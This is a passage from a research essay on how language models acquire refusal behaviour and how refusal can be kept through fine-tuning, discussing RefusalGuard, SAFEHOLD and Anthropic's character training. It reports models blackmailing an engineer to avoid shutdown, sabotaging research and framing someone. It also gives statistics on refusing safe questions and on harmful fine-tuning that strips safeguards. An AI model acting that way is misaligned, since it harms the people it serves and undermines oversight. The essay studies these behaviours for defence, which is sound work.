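The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning. The two researchers gave three of the base models a prompt with safety instructions and five example exchanges, three of which showed how to handle harmful requests. The models complied with at most 7% of harmful requests. Llama refused 48% of safe questions when the examples included both the statement and the reasons, but 19% when they gave reasons alone. Post-training can thus teach a model to refuse safe questions, but a base model can also learn this from a few examples in its prompt.

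A refusal that gives only reasons may never plainly tell users that the model is declining. A possible compromise is to give the reasons first and state the refusal at the end. Llama refused 40% of safe questions with the statement last, compared with 61% with it first.

### Teaching reasons and character

A developer who thinks refusal belongs to the assistant's character would also teach the reasoning outside refusals. Anthropic has tried this. In its earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes responded to fictional dilemmas with extreme measures, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They measured blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, so their results concern bad conduct in general, not refusal alone.

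Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate to only 15%. Training on replies that also explained the ethics of the choice lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset did equally well with conversations that hardly resembled the test, in which a user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The model trained on them also did better on a separate automated audit than the models trained on test-like cases. Anthropic had used test-like cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, but a developer who trains a model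 to refuse requests modelled on JailbreakBench may likewise raise its score on that benchmark without making it much safer elsewhere.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate how much the reasons in the advice dataset's answers contributed to its success. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. The advice format alone therefore had very little effect, and the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways besides their reasoning.

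Kutasov and colleagues also reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, although the documents weren't examples of how to reply. The team thinks that where safety training had gaps, Claude reverted to the AI behavior it had learned from pretraining data, including science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Both results fit the character view, since changing the expected character changed behavior that the later chat training didn't target.

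Another of their changes is more closely related to refusal. Anthropic's harmlessness training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but left the users' requests unchanged. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were no use for those requests. Models often use tools to carry out harmful requests that they refuse in chat, so including tools in refusal training seems worth trying.

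These successes don't mean that teaching character works reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, because they were reporting the methods that had generalized best.

Developers' published guidance is moving in the same direction. Anthropic says Claude's constitution explains its values and the reasons for them, and wants all other training to be consistent with it. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judging each situation. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI intended one earlier version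 to cover every reason for its models to refuse.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around broad values and left more to the model's judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. It kept firm boundaries, and much of the detail it removed concerned style, so it didn't simply replace refusal rules with values. The Spec also only describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Whether training on values produces more selective refusals than training on lists of topics is still an open question.

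### Keeping task training away from refusal

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, and it then complied with 39% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their method lets the model learn the new task while discouraging changes to the part of its activations that controls refusal.

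They first find a small set of refusal directions in the instruct model. They then freeze its weights and train small edits to its activations, using a loss with a penalty:

loss = task loss + λ × (length of the edit along the refusal directions)²

Suppose an edit changes an activation by (3, 4), and the refusal direction is the first coordinate. The penalty is then λ × 3² = 9λ. Training can reduce it by shrinking the 3, and can still adjust the 4 without penalty to learn the task.

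The method makes sense only if ordinary training disturbs those directions, so Asif and Amiri measured how much of the change from task training lay along them. When Llama was trained without the penalty, the part along those directions rose from 12% to 46% of the change's length. Four random directions in a space of that size would account for about 3%. With the penalty, it ended at 20%.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with RefusalGuard after training on harmless data.

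| Model and training data | Harmful requests complied with: ordinary → RefusalGuard | Accuracy on the new task: ordinary → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.0% → 4.2% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 38.0% → 4.5% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.5% → 5.0% | 82.7% → 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | 46.0% → 6.0% | 78.0% → 74.3% |

A loss of 2 to 4 points in accuracy is small relative to that gain in safety. The method lowered scores more when the training data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples raised Llama's compliance on JailbreakBench to 75%, compared with 1.8% under RefusalGuard. But on three tests of general ability, the protected versions of Llama and Gemma 2 9B scored 6 to 10 points lower than the unprotected ones. Asif and Amiri call this a controlled trade-off. But neither version was learning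 maths from those examples, so the edits themselves may have damaged existing abilities. Measuring any damage would require scores for the untouched models.

Ordinary fine-tuning changed weights while RefusalGuard edited activations, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty. A separate experiment held the method constant and varied λ. Without the penalty, Llama complied with 41% of harmful requests and scored 78.1% on ability. With λ at 0.1, the figures were 12% and 77.2%, and with λ at 0.5 they were 7% and 74.9%. The penalty clearly reduced compliance, but even the strongest setting didn't bring it down to the 1% to 2% in the main Llama results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

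RefusalGuard requires the instruct model to have refusal directions, but it doesn't matter whether pretraining or post-training produced them. It also preserves whatever effects those directions have, including mistakes. If a court fine-tuned a model to stop refusing paragraphs from criminal judgments, for example, the penalty might hinder that change.

### Rehearsing refusals during fine-tuning

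SAFEHOLD, the defence that Tian and colleagues built after finding that probes could still detect harm in models fine-tuned to comply, puts the middle position into practice. If a model still recognises harm, a provider should protect the link from recognition to refusal. Before seeing a customer's data, the provider chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. Every training update then uses a combined loss:

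loss = loss on the customer's data + 0.6 × anchoring loss + 1.0 × refusal loss

The anchoring loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply have moved from the original model's, averaged over the eight requests. The refusal loss trains the model to produce the whole standard refusal.

Protecting the whole refusal matters because harmful fine-tuning can stop a model from finishing a refusal it has started. Even base models usually finish the refusals they start, but one of the code models often did not. For 32 of the 110 harmful requests tested, it had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, yet it still produced harmful content for 22 of those 32.

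Results for partial versions of SAFEHOLD agree with this. Averaged over five models and three sets of harmful coding requests, compliance was 72% with anchoring alone and 62% when the provider also trained the first token of the refusal. It was 43% when the provider trained the full refusal without anchoring, and 23% with the complete method. With the best of five rival defences, compliance was 47%.

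| Average over five models | Harmful coding requests complied with | Safe XSTest questions refused | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct models | 52% | 4.3% | 42% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95% | 59.0% | 38% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with SAFEHOLD | 23% | 2.7% | 48% |

SAFEHOLD strengthened refusal, with the protected models complying less than half as often as the originals. This is not very surprising, because each update combined one customer example with eight refusals. Compliance even fell from 36% to 23% during a second pass through the harmful data. A provider using this method is in effect continuing safety training while the customer trains the model.

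The table also shows that models trained to comply with harmful requests refused 59% of safe questions, which is odd, and the paper gives no reason. The improvement in programming is also unexpected, because the models were trained on general harmful requests, not code. Fine-tuning may have changed how the models formatted their answers. Until someone explains these results, the apparent gains over the original models deserve caution.

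The assumption that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning also needs qualifying. Undefended fine-tuning turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by an average of 54 degrees, while SAFEHOLD limited the turn to 20 degrees. After a large turn, a newly trained probe could still detect harmful requests, but the parts of the network that used the old direction might not respond to the new one, so the model could still recognize harm without refusing.

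Asif and Amiri's results similarly suggest that some recognition of harm remains after harmful fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned Llama and Gemma 2 9B models complied with about 70% of harmful requests but still scored 0.87 to 0.89 out of 1 for showing awareness that a request was harmful. That score is based only on the wording of the replies, and Asif and Amiri don't test harm recognition separately inside the model. They argue that fine-tuning displaces the refusal structure itself.

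The results were sensitive to the weight on the refusal loss. In DeepSeek's code model, compliance was 35% at the default weight, 70% at half the default and 59% at double. Refusals of safe questions rose from zero at the default to 20% at half and 24% at double. The default gave the lowest average compliance in all five models, but the team compared the weights on the same benchmarks it used for its main results. A provider would need to tune the weight again for a new model and test it on requests not used for tuning.

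The extra refusals also add computation to every update. The main experiments used only harmful training data, so they don't show how well the method would serve a customer with a legitimate dataset. Both SAFEHOLD and RefusalGuard require the provider to control the fine-tuning, so neither protects an open model that someone else trains on their own computers. Any lasting protection for such a model would have to come from earlier stages of training, perhaps including pretraining.

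### Choosing which model to test

Testing a base model can show what pretraining contributed, such as some recognition of harm or an ability to refuse when the prompt shows how. The base models that Kim and Kim prompted with examples had low compliance, which is evidence of that ability. Developers can't use this result to predict how often the same models would decline a question asked without examples, let alone how an instruct version would behave.

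To measure how often users will meet a refusal, developers have to test the released instruct model with the system prompt and tools that users will have. But its refusal rate is weak evidence about the base model. Mistral's instruct version of its 7B model complied with 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. When Kim and Kim fine-tuned the base version on the standard refusals, it complied with 1% and 0%. The base model could evidently learn to refuse, so the released model's high compliance must come from how Mistral trained it.

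A third option is to fine-tune the base model to answer as an assistant without showing it any refusals. This removes much of the rambling that makes base models hard to score, and the refusals that remain are ones nobody deliberately taught. An and colleagues trained several models on human-written replies with no added refusals. Llama 3.1 8B already refused fairly selectively, while Gemma 2 9B hardly did. Llama's pretraining seems to have left a tendency to refuse that Gemma's did not, at least under this fine-tuning.

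The test works only if the training data contains no refusals, including replies that only give reasons for declining. A developer would need to check for these, then compare the resulting model with a copy trained on the same data plus refusals.

A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model should also test whether the instruct version still refuses after ordinary, harmless training. Models with similar refusal rates at release can differ greatly in how well refusal survives further training, as did the Olmo 2 copies that finished pretraining on different text.
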